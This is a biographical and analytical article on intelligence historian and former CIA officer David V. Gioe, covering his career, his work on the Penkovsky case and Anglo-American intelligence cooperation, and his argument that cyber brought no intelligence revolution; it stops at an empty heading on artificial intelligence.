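# David V. Gioe: CIA officer and historian of intelligence

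## Career: from the FBI and CIA to West Point and King's College London

David V. Gioe is an American historian of intelligence and a former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer. He holds a visiting professorship in intelligence and international security at King's College London, where he belongs to the Department of War Studies, and he earlier taught history at the United States Military Academy at West Point. He writes mainly about how the American and British secret services cooperate and how they recruit and run spies, and about Russia's use of disinformation.

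Intelligence history is the study of what secret services did and how it affected governments and wars. Evidence is hard to get because these services keep their files closed for decades and then open only some of them. Historians therefore rely on declassified records, which are once-secret government documents that the state has released to the public, often with parts removed. A well-known example is the CIA's daily briefing for the American president of 6 August 2001, which warned that Osama bin Laden was determined to strike in the United States. The government released it in April 2004, so anyone can now read it and argue about what the White House should have done.

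Following Gioe's career requires some intelligence vocabulary. Human intelligence, or HUMINT, is information obtained from people, above all from recruited secret sources. A CIA operations officer recruits and runs those sources, usually abroad, using tradecraft, the methods for meeting them, communicating and avoiding detection. An analyst works mostly at a desk, weighing reports that others have collected and writing assessments for decision-makers. The intelligence cycle is the standard model of the whole process, from setting requirements through collection and analysis to delivery. Counterintelligence means finding and thwarting other countries' spies. Covert action is meant to influence events abroad while hiding the sponsoring government's role.

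Intelligence liaison is cooperation between the intelligence services of different states. The standard example is the UK-USA Agreement of 1946. In *The Foundations of Anglo-American Intelligence Sharing*, Michael Goodman (2015), a King's historian who has often written with Gioe, treats it as the backbone of the two countries' sharing of signals intelligence (intercepted communications) to this day.

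### Government service

Gioe has a BA from Wheaton College and an MA from Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service, according to his official King's College London profile, *David V Gioe*. The profile does not date either degree or specify which of the two American Wheaton Colleges he attended.

The fullest chronology of his subsequent career is an author profile at The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics. It predates his move to London in 2021. He joined the National Security Division of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in 2001 as a Presidential Management Fellow. This federal scheme brings people with graduate degrees into government, so he had probably finished at Georgetown by then. He worked first on economic espionage, the theft of commercial secrets for a foreign power, and later on counterterrorism. The switch may have followed the attacks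 of 11 September 2001, but the profile does not give months.

In 2003 he moved to the CIA as a counterterrorism analyst in the Counterterrorist Center. He then earned what the profile calls "field tradecraft certification" and served several tours as an operations officer in the Middle East and Europe. The software company Finastra, which listed him as a speaker at one of its events, writes in *David Gioe* that his work abroad ranged from counterintelligence to covert action.

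Little more is publicly known about his CIA career. The biographies do not name the countries, date the tours or describe any operations, and they come from universities, publishers and event organisers rather than from the CIA. They are enough to establish that he trained for and did the kind of work he now writes about, but not how well he did it or how much it mattered. Readers therefore have reason to take Gioe seriously on the routine of the job when he draws on experience to explain how officers handle a source, but they cannot check any claim that rests on his experience alone.

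The length of his intelligence career depends on what one counts. An old contributor note at The Portobello Bookshop describes him as a doctoral student who had spent a decade in the US intelligence community. A decade from 2001 would put his departure from full-time intelligence work at about 2011, and his time at the CIA at about eight years. King's College London credits him with a "quarter century of public service" in intelligence and national security. Both can be true, because he kept serving as a reserve officer long after he became an academic, but he did not spend twenty-five years running secret sources.

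Gioe also served as an officer in the US Navy Reserve, whose members mostly serve part-time alongside civilian jobs. He was a division officer in the Office of Naval Intelligence and a department head at the Joint Analysis Center at RAF Molesworth, in England. He later had an assignment with the Defense Attaché Service of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence organisation. Attachés are military officers who represent their armed forces at embassies, which explains why the University of South Florida, where he is a non-resident senior fellow, calls him a former intelligence officer and "military diplomat".

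In 2015 he deployed with the Combined Joint Task Force – Horn of Africa, an American military command in East Africa, as its director for human intelligence and counterintelligence. Finastra gives his title as "chief" rather than director, almost certainly for the same post, and adds that he received the Defense Meritorious Service Medal for it. He also holds a graduate certificate in strategic studies from the US Naval War College. He has since retired from the reserve with the rank of commander, according to *CSi People*, the staff page of the Cambridge Security Initiative, a British educational charity for which he teaches.

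### Cambridge and West Point

Gioe took his doctorate at the University of Cambridge, where he was a member of Corpus Christi College. The bookshop's note about him appears beside notes on the historians Len Scott and Christopher Andrew, with whom he edited a 2014 book on the Cuban missile crisis, so he was probably still working on his thesis shortly before the book came out. His profiles at King's, South Florida and the Cambridge charity do not give the thesis title, the year of the degree or his supervisor's name.

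The University of South Florida and Finastra describe Gioe's doctorate as a PhD in Politics and International Studies, while King's College London mentions only a PhD from Cambridge. These descriptions are compatible with each other and with his academic career as a historian, since Politics and International Studies is a department at Cambridge where a student can write a thesis on the history of intelligence. The more specific description is probably right, although South Florida and Finastra may both have copied it from a text that Gioe supplied.

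Gioe started at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, as an assistant professor. His contributor page at the national security publication Lawfare, *David V. Gioe*, gives his field as history, and World Politics Review's *David Gioe* gives it as military history. He later became an associate professor with tenure. Neither appointment has a published start date. Both pages carry a standard notice that his analysis is his own and does not necessarily reflect the views of the Department of Defense or the US government. He wrote his commentary from those years while employed by the US government, but it is not a statement of government policy.

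Alongside the professorship he was History Fellow of the Army Cyber Institute, a research body at West Point that studies conflict in computer networks. The army founded the institute in 2012, according to *Why cyber?* (Beum, 2020). Army Secretary John McHugh cut the ribbon at its formal opening on 3 October 2014, according to *SecArmy officially opens Cyber Institute at West Point* (Bunkley, 2014). The army had recently created a cyber branch for its officers, and six cadets from that year's graduating class were to be among the first to join it.

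Beum, an army major who worked at the institute, called it a think tank that looks five to ten years ahead and asks where technology is going, how the army might use it and how an enemy might use it against the army. The institute does not run cyber operations. Its staff seek out and form partnerships with people in universities and industry whose work could help. As of 2020, it also supplied instructors to nine of West Point's academic departments, so its concerns reached cadets who were not studying computing. It is now part of the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, according to West Point's *Army Cyber Institute*.

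The U.S. Army's *The Army Cyber Institute* (2015) justified having historians at the institute on the grounds that problems in cyberspace cross disciplines, and it listed law, policy, ethics and history among the fellows' specialities, alongside computer science and electrical engineering. The post closely matched Gioe's interests. In much of his writing he asks whether digital technology has really changed spying and propaganda, and one of his edited books, published in 2024, deals with cyber competition between great powers. There is no public record of what he did day to day as History Fellow, so the institute's mission is evidence of the setting he worked in but not of his contribution to it.

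### King's College London and current posts

While still at West Point, Gioe was a visiting senior research fellow in the Department of War Studies at King's, according to The Conversation. From 2021 to 2025 he was a British Academy Global Professor in the same department. The British Academy, the United Kingdom's national body for the humanities and social sciences, funded the fixed-term professorship to support a project on how state intelligence services use social media and disinformation. Since 2025 his title at King's has been Visiting Professor. He may have held that title earlier, because some profiles from the funded years list both.

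The end of his time at West Point is harder to date. King's College London places his West Point professorship before the British Academy post, and the Cambridge Security Initiative calls him "formerly" an associate professor there. But *Professor David Gioe FRHistS*, a contributor page at RUSI, a London defence think tank, lists him at both West Point and King's. So does *David Gioe*, a page dated August 2026 on War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. That page also still lists him as a Global Professor, although that post had ended by then.

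Gioe has almost certainly left West Point. The King's and Cambridge profiles, which also record the end of the British Academy post, agree on this, and War Room's page is plainly out of date. RUSI's page is harder to dismiss because it gives his current King's title, but it may simply have kept an old line about West Point. The exact year he left is unclear. The Portobello Bookshop's *David V. Gioe*, a contributor note for the 2024 book on cyber competition, lists him at both West Point and King's. The Cambridge Security Initiative's *People*, an older version of its staff page that is still online, describes him as a former West Point professor while he was still a Global Professor and a serving reserve officer. He may have kept his West Point post on leave for the first year or two in London, but that is a guess. The University of Oxford's *Dr David Gioe* lists him under King's alone for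 his talks there in January and October 2022.

The main weakness of these profiles as evidence is that they are not independent of each other. Nearly the same sentence about his Cambridge posts appears at King's, The Conversation, War Room and South Florida, and the profile at KCSI, the King's Centre for the Study of Intelligence, repeats the whole of the main King's biography. Organisations usually ask contributors for a paragraph about themselves and print it, so the pages that describe his service in the FBI and the CIA may all rest on Gioe's own account, which nobody seems to dispute. A smaller weakness is that some pages are out of date. The British Academy's *Professor David Gioe*, for instance, still marks his project as ongoing, though this misleads only readers who don't know the dates.

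The evidence for Gioe's academic career is stronger than the evidence for his intelligence career, because King's College London is a reliable source on whom it employed, and the British Academy on whom it funded.

Gioe is also an elected Fellow of the Royal Historical Society (FRHistS). The society elects historians for their contribution to scholarship. The fellowship is useful professional recognition for a historian whose doctorate may be in politics, but it is not an endorsement of any particular book or argument.

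His other continuing post is at the Cambridge Security Initiative, where he is Director of Studies and co-convener of the International Security and Intelligence programme. Sir Richard Dearlove, who headed Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) from 1999 to 2004, has chaired the charity since its foundation in 2017. Its *About CSi* describes it as a bridge between business, government and universities. Gioe's role is academic, and he is not among the six trustees listed in the Charity Commission's *Trustees THE CAMBRIDGE SECURITY INITIATIVE 2017*, though Goodman, his frequent co-author, joined the board in March 2025.

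The programme follows Cambridge teaching methods, but the charity awards no degrees, and each student's home university decides whether the course earns credit. Students meet a specialist five times in groups of up to six and write a 3,500-word essay. They also attend lectures and seminars on subjects such as the intelligence cycle, liaison, human intelligence and covert action. The reading list in the Cambridge Security Initiative's *The International Security and Intelligence Programme* includes six pieces that Gioe wrote or co-wrote, three of them for the opening lecture on the American approach to intelligence.

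For a seminar on the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, the students work from two primary sources: the CIA briefing of 6 August 2001 and a message sent that July from the FBI's Phoenix office, in which an agent warned about suspected extremists training at American flight schools. Gioe worked on counterterrorism for both agencies in the years just after those warnings.

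## Histories built on declassified CIA and British records

Much of Gioe's historical work rests on documents like the two warnings that his Cambridge students read. Such documents are hard to use as evidence because officials wrote them for colleagues and the service that owns them chose which to release. A historian has to ask who wrote each file, what that person knew at the time, and why it is public when others on the same subject are not.

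For a long time most historians barely mentioned secret services. In 1984, Christopher Andrew, later one of Gioe's co-editors, and David Dilks called intelligence the "missing dimension" of history, as the CIA's *Pursuit of Intel History* recounts. Britain has since let chosen historians use closed files to write official histories of the Security Service (MI5), the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) and the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. Goodman wrote the committee's history. Official histories fill large gaps, but other historians can't check them against the closed files, and the SIS volume stops in 1949.

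### What the services release and withhold

Oleg Penkovsky was a colonel in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, whom the CIA and SIS ran jointly as a spy in 1961 and 1962. In 1992 the CIA released a vast amount of material on him, including transcripts of all his meetings with American and British officers. Jeremy Duns, who wrote a book on the case, read more than 1,400 pages of it. Duns writes in *The Slow Drip Of History* that SIS has never released a single document, and that it indirectly asked him to cut several facts from his book, including one that had appeared in an obituary in *The Times* and another that was on Wikipedia.

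The CIA's deletions can be just as odd. In 2014 it released an interview with Rodney Carlson, who had worked on the case as a junior officer. The agency blacked out his name but left in a footnote citing a book that names him and discusses a meeting he describes in the interview. It also removed nearly two full pages.

The CIA has opened its files on the Penkovsky operation but MI6 has not, so historians see it mostly from the American side. They could easily underestimate the role of the British, even though Penkovsky's main contact in Moscow was the wife of a British intelligence officer.

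An intelligence service can also shape the story through what it publishes. In 1964 the CIA turned the tapes of Penkovsky's meetings into a memoir, *The Penkovskiy Papers*, which purported to be his diary, though he never kept one. Randy Burkett of the CIA's History Staff recounts this in the agency's *Review Essay The Courier* (2022), and says that the substance was true and that the compilers kept even Penkovsky's factual errors. That may be so, but the agency did not admit producing the book until a congressional investigation in 1976. Until then, readers could not know that the CIA had chosen its contents. In its current introduction to the released files, *Lt. Col. Oleg Penkovsky*, the agency still says that his recruitment "lessened the tensions of the Cold War."

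Recent decades are harder to document. Michael Smith, a British writer on intelligence, gave nearly 400 pages of his history of Anglo-American cooperation to the years from 1941 to 1974 and fewer than a hundred to everything since, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Real Special Relationship*. Some of that imbalance is Smith's choice, but closed files probably account for much of the rest.

Despite these faults, archives can discredit a popular story. Many books credit William Stephenson, who ran British intelligence from New York during the Second World War, with getting William Donovan appointed as America's first central intelligence chief in 1941. Seeger (2026) explains in *The Origin of the US-UK Intelligence "Special Relationship"* that the historian Thomas Troy used archival material to build a timeline in which the idea came from the American side. The main evidence for Stephenson's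 role is his own claim, made after Donovan's death.

### *The CIA and the Pursuit of Security*

*The CIA and the Pursuit of Security* (Dylan, Gioe and Goodman, 2020) tells the agency's history through its declassified documents, each with a commentary explaining its context. The 25 chapters run from the CIA's creation in 1947 to its troubles under President Trump. Michael Morell, a former deputy director and twice acting director of the agency, wrote the foreword.

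Dylan and colleagues cover subjects that are uncomfortable for the CIA, though the source of the foreword might suggest a flattering book and the publisher advertises the agency's "remarkable successes". They give chapters to the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, CIA officer Aldrich Ames's sale of secrets to Moscow, the mistaken intelligence on Iraqi weapons, and the detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects.

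Congress or an independent commission investigated several of these episodes and forced papers into the open. The congressional inquiries of 1975 and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which also have chapters, led to similar releases. A successful operation that stayed secret may produce no public documents, so anyone who writes the CIA's history from released records is likely to know its public failures better than its secret successes, whatever they think of the agency.

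The book does not allot space simply by importance either. The longest chapter, at about 44 pages, covers Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have mistaken for preparations for a nuclear attack. The imposition of martial law in Poland in 1981 gets about 38 pages, while the Bay of Pigs and the Cuban Missile Crisis share 15. The most likely reason is that the documents differ in length. The book concentrates far less on the early Cold War than Smith's does, and more than 60 percent of its main text covers 1975 and after. But the two closing chapters, on Russian interference in the 2016 election and on the Trump administration, total only about 22 pages.

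The Berlin Tunnel, the subject of the third chapter, shows why documents of this kind need a commentary. In the mid-1950s the CIA and SIS dug from the American sector of Berlin into the Soviet sector and tapped cables carrying Soviet military telephone traffic. The taps ran for about eleven months, until Soviet troops broke into the tunnel in April 1956 and showed it to the press. That August the CIA reviewed the evidence, including the cable traffic and recordings from a microphone in the tap chamber, and concluded that the Soviets had found the tunnel by chance.

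The 1956 review was careful but wrong. George Blake, an SIS officer spying for the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had told Moscow about the plan before the digging began. The KGB let the tunnel operate for months to protect him, and he did not confess until 1961. The review is authentic and was written by people who had no reason to deceive their superiors. It is good evidence of what the CIA believed that summer, but a student who read it alone would get a false account of the affair.

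Commentary can add what the writer of a document did not know, but not what the CIA still withholds. The CIA chose which documents to release, and the editors then chose which of those to include. Readers can check the editors' interpretations against the documents reproduced in the book, which most intelligence books don't allow. The historian Daniel Lomas (2022) assessed the whole book in a three-page review for *Diplomacy & Statecraft*.

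### The Cuban Missile Crisis and Oleg Penkovsky

In October 1962, American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and after days in which nuclear war seemed possible, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Documents on the crisis became public in stages. The Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* notes that by the late 1990s the US government had published its diplomatic papers, scholars had obtained more through freedom of information requests, and former Soviet officers had written memoirs.

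Gioe, Scott and Andrew (2014), in *An International History of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, therefore had many documents to work with, but one of their main themes is that documents can mislead. For example, a chapter on the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command, which would have carried British nuclear weapons to their targets, uses the recollections of aircrew to challenge accounts based on official records. Stephenson's claim about Donovan shows that memory can be wrong too. Neither kind of evidence deserves automatic preference, so historians need to look for places where one can test the other.

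Gioe wrote the eighth chapter of the volume, "Handling HERO: Joint Anglo-American Tradecraft in the Case of Oleg Penkovsky". It describes how the British and American services jointly ran Penkovsky, whose codename was HERO. As a former operations officer, Gioe has something to add on this subject. The other chapters cover subjects including the BBC, Australia and Italian politics.

According to Burkett's essay, Penkovsky spent eight months looking for someone who would take him on. In August 1960 he gave two American students in Moscow envelopes for the US embassy, containing an offer to spy and a list of dead drops, hiding places where a spy can leave material for a handler to collect. The CIA then had no station in Moscow. In April 1961 he persuaded Greville Wynne, a British businessman who already passed reports to SIS, to carry a package of papers to the British. The CIA and SIS found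 that he had approached them both, and they agreed to handle him jointly.

A week later Penkovsky arrived in London with a Soviet trade delegation. The CIA and SIS booked rooms in the delegation's hotel, where two officers from each service questioned him 17 times, for 52 hours in all, and trained him to use a miniature camera. Meanwhile support officers bought everything on a long shopping list he had brought from family and friends, which gave him an excuse for his absences. Wynne also had a reason to visit him in Moscow, to deliver what he could not carry home, and the presents helped Penkovsky start conversations with senior Soviet officers who liked to complain about Khrushchev.

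Penkovsky's regular contact in Moscow was Janet Chisholm, whose husband Roderick headed the SIS station there. On 2 July 1961 she met Penkovsky at a playground near her flat and took seven rolls of film from him. Later that year they met briefly in the entrance halls of apartment buildings. According to an extract from Duns's book in The Moscow Times (2015), Harold Shergold, one of the SIS officers from the London meetings, had reasoned that the KGB would never suspect anything so improbable. The head of SIS agreed, and thought dead drops and safe houses were even riskier.

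The plan was bold but obviously flawed, because Blake had identified Roderick Chisholm to the KGB years before, which made his wife a natural person to watch. KGB officers photographed Wynne going into the couple's flat. Burkett says they missed the first playground meeting, but by January 1962 they had a photograph of Penkovsky with Mrs Chisholm.

When the Chisholms left in July 1962, Carlson of the CIA took over and wore an agreed tie-pin so that Penkovsky would recognise him. Penkovsky made his last delivery on 27 August, in a bathroom at a party for an American tobacco delegation. It included 600 pages of photographed documents. Early in September the KGB poisoned Penkovsky to get him into hospital, searched his flat and found the camera. The Soviet Union executed him in May 1963.

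It is still unclear how the KGB first detected him, and little more can be established without its files. The Russians say it was through routine surveillance, and most Western writers accept this. Leonard McCoy, a CIA officer on the case, thought the likelier source was one of two Americans spying for Moscow. Carlson suspected there was "probably a lot more" to it, because a KGB officer had said in 1990 that the real method was still secret.

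The larger dispute is over how much Penkovsky mattered. Everyone agrees that he supplied the manual for the SS-4, a medium-range missile that the Soviets later sent to Cuba. Burkett argues that analysts combined his material with photographs from the U-2 spy plane to work out which weapons were being installed and when they would be operational, and that this gave Kennedy the confidence to choose a blockade over air strikes or an invasion. Jerrold Schecter, co-author of *The Spy Who Saved the World*, had made much the same case in a 1993 exchange in The New York Review of Books.

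His opponent there, the writer Thomas Powers, accepted that the manual helped but called it "only one factor among many". The U-2 found the missiles in Cuba. Satellite photographs had already persuaded the defence secretary that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles. Penkovsky gave no warning of either of the two most dangerous Soviet moves while he was a spy, the building of the Berlin Wall and the shipment of missiles to Cuba.

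Benjamin Fischer goes much further in *Penkovsky, the Spy Who Tried to Destroy the World* (2021). He considers Penkovsky's contribution exaggerated and in places falsified, and describes him as urging a preventive war and wanting to blow up Moscow. He also disputes the claim about timing. According to Soviet-era sources he quotes in SPYSCAPE's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, the first SS-4 battery was ready to fire on 8 October and a second on 12 October, before the U-2 found the sites on the 14th.

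If those dates are right, Penkovsky's manual did not give Kennedy an accurate idea of how long he had. It may still have influenced his decisions by helping convince him that he had time. Fischer replies that Kennedy's advisers denied this as well, but Schecter had complained that those advisers would not give a spy any credit. Fischer was once the CIA's chief historian, and he and Burkett shared a profession and an employer, so the dispute can't be explained as one between the agency's friends and its enemies. The safest conclusion seems to be that Penkovsky was a very useful source whose manual made the photographs easier to read, but that "saved the world" overstates his role.

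*Oleg Penkovsky, British Intelligence and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2011), by Gioe's co-editor Len Scott, had already discussed the danger of relying on a single source, drawing on British as well as American records. Gioe knows the case against Penkovsky, because he cites Fischer in his review of Smith's history, *Michael Smith, The Real Special Relationship* (2023), but the citation doesn't show that he agrees with Fischer.

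Most of this argument does not affect a study of tradecraft, since how officers met a source does not depend on whether his reports changed history. The claims about what the KGB knew do affect it. Powers thought it a good bet that the KGB had taken control of Penkovsky once it identified him, and Fischer says it let him go on spying for at least ten months under suspicion. Schecter writes that in January 1962 Penkovsky himself warned his handlers that Mrs Chisholm was under surveillance and suggested they stop meeting in public places. He passed her film at diplomatic functions instead, and the two services went on taking material from him until August.

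### Anglo-American clandestine cooperation

The Penkovsky case is one episode in the longer history covered by *Anglo-American clandestine cooperation* (Maguire and Gioe, 2026), a thirty-page chapter on the past, present and future of what its subtitle calls the "Special Intelligence relationship(s)". The bracketed plural matters because American and British agencies deal with each other in several ways at once. *The secrets of the special relationship*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, describes these dealings as a web of parallel arrangements. One arrangement can therefore suffer while the others continue.

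The chapter appears in *Transatlantic Storms in Anglo-American Relations*, a collection edited by James and Kennedy (2026). The editors argue that the alliance outlasts its crises because of its institutions, above all those for nuclear weapons, intelligence and military cooperation. Branden Ventura-Miller, a US Air Force captain, admired the book in his review for Strategic Studies Quarterly. But he complained that it never makes clear when the special relationship began and sometimes treats Britain simply as the dependent partner.

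In an article for The Insider, a Russian investigative news site, Gioe writes that common foreign policy goals, military alliances and, ideally, trust and shared values keep intelligence-sharing arrangements going. He regards sharing without mutual trust as impossible, but argues that Western services still have an interest in keeping their American ties under Trump.

In June 1942 the American and British sabotage organisations signed a twelve-page agreement that divided much of the world between them, with India going to the British and China to the Americans. Seeger compares the agreement to a merger between two companies. Claude Dansey, the deputy head of SIS, thought Donovan had little to offer SIS.

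The relationship has often been strained since. Kim Philby, a senior SIS officer who spied for Moscow, and the rest of his Cambridge circle "all but destroyed trust" in British reliability, according to E-International Relations' *The Redemption of British-American Special Intelligence Relationship*. The Suez Crisis of 1956 set the two governments against each other in the Middle East, and many observers declared the alliance over after the withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021. Cooperation continued each time. The Cipher Brief's reviewer thought that even an American president's "bizarre allegations" against the agencies had not affected it.

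Matthew Savill, an analyst at the think tank RUSI, is less sure about the present. He says in RUSI's *The Rest is Classified* (2026) that allies have always disagreed over policy, but that friction between the US government and its own intelligence community is new. After many American intelligence leaders were removed at the start of Trump's second term, he argued that Britain would have to consider the United States "a less reliable intelligence partner".

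Savill's point weakens the argument from resilience. The case studies in James and Kennedy's book come almost entirely from the twentieth century, for which archives are open, and they show agencies carrying on while presidents and prime ministers quarrelled. They are good evidence that the institutions can withstand a political dispute, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a government attacks the institutions themselves. The files that would settle the matter will probably stay closed for decades.

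## Whether new technology transforms intelligence work

Gioe's histories mostly deal with one operation or relationship at a time, but he has also asked whether computer networks have changed intelligence work as deeply as they have changed everyday life. In *Intelligence in the Cyber Era* (2020), Gioe, Goodman and Tim Stevens, a specialist in global security at King's, conclude that the "cyber era" brought a technological revolution but no intelligence revolution. They write mainly about the American and British services, with some Soviet and Russian examples, and rely more on published histories, press reports and official statements than on new archival research.

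### Three tests for a revolution

Writers on intelligence had used the word "revolution" loosely for years, and hardly anyone had explained what a revolution in intelligence would consist of. In the 1990s strategists debated a "revolution in military affairs", the idea that joining sensors, commanders and weapons in one information system would transform war. Eric Denece argued that intelligence had gone through its own revolution, and a 2005 RAND report said that American intelligence needed one.

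Gioe and colleagues took their definition from Lucas Kello, a political scientist who believes that cyberspace has brought a revolution in international relations. They agree with him about that, and they adapt three of his criteria to intelligence. An intelligence revolution would have to:

- change the nature and practice of intelligence work rapidly;
- disrupt the system as a whole;
- reorder the intelligence capabilities of states.

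They find that cyber meets none of the three criteria. It transformed intelligence work gradually, with little immediate disruption. Some states and non-state groups gained ground, but none displaced the leading intelligence powers through cyber alone.

### Radio and the other waves

Gioe and his colleagues base their case for evolution on history, comparing five waves of technology. Four come from David Omand, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Gioe and his colleagues added the fifth, aircraft and satellites.

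- Radio let services pick messages out of the air.
- Programmable computers grew partly out of wartime codebreaking and automated some of the work of analysis.
- Aircraft and satellites photographed places that spies could hardly reach.
- Electro-optics, which includes lasers and fibre-optic cables, made it possible to store and send huge amounts of digital information.
- The internet, widely open to the public from 1991, connected all of this across borders.

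Radio is their most detailed example. Britain was reading other people's messages long before radio. The Post Office opened letters, and separate organisations intercepted telegrams and broke codes, but they seldom coordinated. Guglielmo Marconi came to London in 1896 to find money for his wireless system, and the government quickly saw its military uses. Even so, the War Office and the Admiralty were surprised at the start of the First World War when Marconi's researchers found the air full of radio messages.

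Within a few months naval intelligence had reorganised. Its codebreakers in Room 40 began to read German signals with the help of captured codebooks, and a new station at Scarborough listened to the German fleet. The army and the Foreign Office got codebreaking units too. In 1919 Britain created the Government Code and Cypher School, which regularly read Japanese, American and Italian messages between the wars. Other governments had also learned from the war, and by 1939 many had upgraded their codes.

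Germany relied on the Enigma cipher machine and trusted it too much. Polish codebreakers began the attack on it, and the British broke it through intensive work at Bletchley Park, the school's wartime home. Codebreakers there deciphered about 39,000 Enigma reports a month in 1941 and 90,000 a month late in the war.

The story fits a pattern in which services adopt a technology, their rivals respond, and the advantage goes to whoever organises best. But radio also complicates the argument. The historian John Ferris, whom Gioe and colleagues cite, dates "modern intelligence" from the First World War and calls the work on Enigma a "cryptological revolution". Gioe and his colleagues never apply their three tests to radio. If radio passes, cyber's failure is an interesting result, because cyber has fallen short of a real precedent. If even radio and Enigma fail, the tests are so strict that we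 learn little about cyber from its failure.

Aircraft and satellites are stronger evidence of continuity. They changed how the superpowers spent their intelligence budgets, but analysts still combined the photographs with other reports and passed the results to policymakers much as before. The main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, when analysts used photographs together with Penkovsky's reports. Gioe and his colleagues say this combination helped Kennedy defuse the crisis and "arguably, avoid World War III". Gioe is therefore closer to Burkett than to Fischer in the dispute over Penkovsky, although he and his co-authors don't credit the spy alone.

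### Collection, analysis and cyber attack

The change is greatest in collection. A service once had to get physically close to a secret or recruit someone who could, but a hacker can now steal it from another continent and plausibly deny it. In 2015 the US government disclosed a breach at its Office of Personnel Management that may have exposed the records of nearly 22 million current and former federal employees. The files included security vetting records, which could help a foreign service identify undercover officers or blackmail people. Gioe and colleagues say that investigators linked the theft to China, and they admit that such an operation before digital networks is "all but impossible to conceive".

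They reply that bulk collection and tampering with equipment both have precedents. The Berlin Tunnel produced about half a million intercepted telephone calls. In the 1980s Soviet operatives bugged sixteen electronic typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow and read what staff typed before anyone could encrypt it. These are good precedents for the aims of a modern cyber operation, but not for the scale of one that affected 22 million people. Gioe has warned elsewhere about careless historical analogies.

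The better reply is that volume matters less than it seems. Edward Snowden, who leaked files from the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service, reportedly took more than a million American documents. But a well-placed source who stays in post can find the answer to a new question even if it isn't in a stolen archive. Gioe and colleagues suspect that the NSA gets diminishing returns from collecting so much data.

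Analysts have to make sense of all this material. According to press accounts, one NSA programme collected 200 million text messages a day in 2011. Agencies increasingly use algorithms to find leads that no analyst had thought to look for. Gioe and colleagues accept that this is a new way of producing knowledge, but point out that it produces many false positives, which people then have to investigate, and that machine learning can reinforce hidden biases. They also cite a figure in the technology's favour, the NSA's claim that intelligence from one search system, XKEYSCORE, had led to the capture of over 300 terrorists by 2008, though outsiders have no good way to check it.

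Offensive cyber operations, which sabotage or degrade an opponent's systems, come closest to giving intelligence agencies a new power. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. Gioe and colleagues think people overstate what such weapons achieve on their own. Good ones take a lot of time and money, and using one shows victims which weakness to repair and lets them copy the tool. Ash Carter, a former US defence secretary, was "disappointed" with cyber weapons in the war against Islamic State, partly because intelligence agencies did not want to lose the access they used for spying. Gioe and colleagues add that documents declassified later showed some American successes against the group.

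Where analysts work has probably changed less than what they work on. In another 2020 article, Gioe considered whether American intelligence analysts can telework. The question was pressing in the first year of the pandemic because classified files normally stay inside secure buildings. *The Solitary Intelligence Officer* (Mohr, 2025) describes a partial solution. Mohr, a Defense Department analyst, spent three years in Colorado as a member of a team in Washington and found that the arrangement can work. But he worked in a secure environment, which he distinguishes from telework at home, and he is only one analyst.

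### How well the argument holds up

Whether technology has transformed intelligence work depends largely on the definition of transformation. Gioe and colleagues set out to judge the nature and practice of intelligence work, but they base their conclusion largely on its purpose. They write that the "central rationale" has barely altered because agencies still gather what an adversary wants to hide, reduce uncertainty for decision-makers and try to avoid detection. That is true, but it would have been true after almost any invention, and by the same standard gunpowder did not revolutionise war.

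The test about states' capabilities has a similar problem. Gioe and colleagues ask whether any state has overtaken the leading powers "solely" by exploiting cyber. Countries rarely rise for a single reason, so hardly any technology could meet that condition.

Applying the test properly would also require looking closely at countries outside the Anglo-American world, above all China, which appears in the article mainly as a suspected thief of American data. The authors acknowledge that political and legal limits in the United States and Britain may have held back what would otherwise count as a revolution, while authoritarian states have shown no such restraint. The lack of a revolution may therefore partly reflect choices made in two countries, and a study centred on Beijing could have reached a different conclusion. The article ends with the words "Perhaps the revolution in intelligence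 is yet to come."

The evidence is also older than the publication date suggests. Many of the web pages cited in the notes were accessed in December 2018 or March 2019. The article is persuasive about what networked computers had done to American and British intelligence by then, but it can't settle what later technology will do and doesn't claim to.

### Human intelligence in the digital age

Gioe (2017), in *‘The More Things Change’*, had already reached a similar view of human intelligence. He argues that technology affects every stage of the work, from choosing a target to processing what a source reports, and has even changed parts of how officers recruit sources. It both helps and hinders officers. But he holds that personal interaction remains central to the job, and that online contact cannot replace the bond between officer and source.

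New technology hinders intelligence officers largely because the other side can now look up more about them. The Lobo Institute's *The Relevance of HUMINT in the Digital Era* cites Gioe's chapter on biometrics and on online information about intelligence officers, both of which make it harder to go unnoticed in closely watched countries. Counterintelligence services have always checked people's stories, but Gioe notes in *'The More Things Change'* that they can now easily do so in real time, which gives them the advantage.

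Leaks also endanger sources. In the 2020 article, Gioe and colleagues report that Britain moved important agents out of Russia and China after Snowden's disclosures. They add that America's failure to keep its secrets has jeopardised future collection, and cite an earlier essay by Gioe on the costs of mass leaks.

The claim about the personal bond is harder to test. Gioe writes that George Smiley, John le Carré's fictional spymaster, "would surely maintain" it, but a fictional character's view isn't evidence. Gioe's own years as an operations officer give the claim more support.

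Gioe addresses an obvious counterexample, Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow and never met his handlers in person. He regards the case as nearly unique because Hanssen was a professional who could dictate his own terms and whose information was beyond reproach. This explanation is sensible, since a service that can't judge a source by his material will want to meet him. But a service that had run other valuable sources entirely at a distance would have good reason to hide it, so outsiders can't know how rare such cases are.

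Gioe's general advice in 2017 was that case officers (also called operations officers), their managers and the politicians above them need to understand how technology affects their operations and how inventive hostile counterintelligence can be. He returned to the subject with Tony Manganello in *Smart new world: adapting human intelligence for the digital age*, which the journal Intelligence and National Security published online in October 2025, according to KCSI. The article again considers how digital advances affect clandestine human intelligence, and its subtitle refers to adapting the practice, not replacing it.

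### Artificial intelligence

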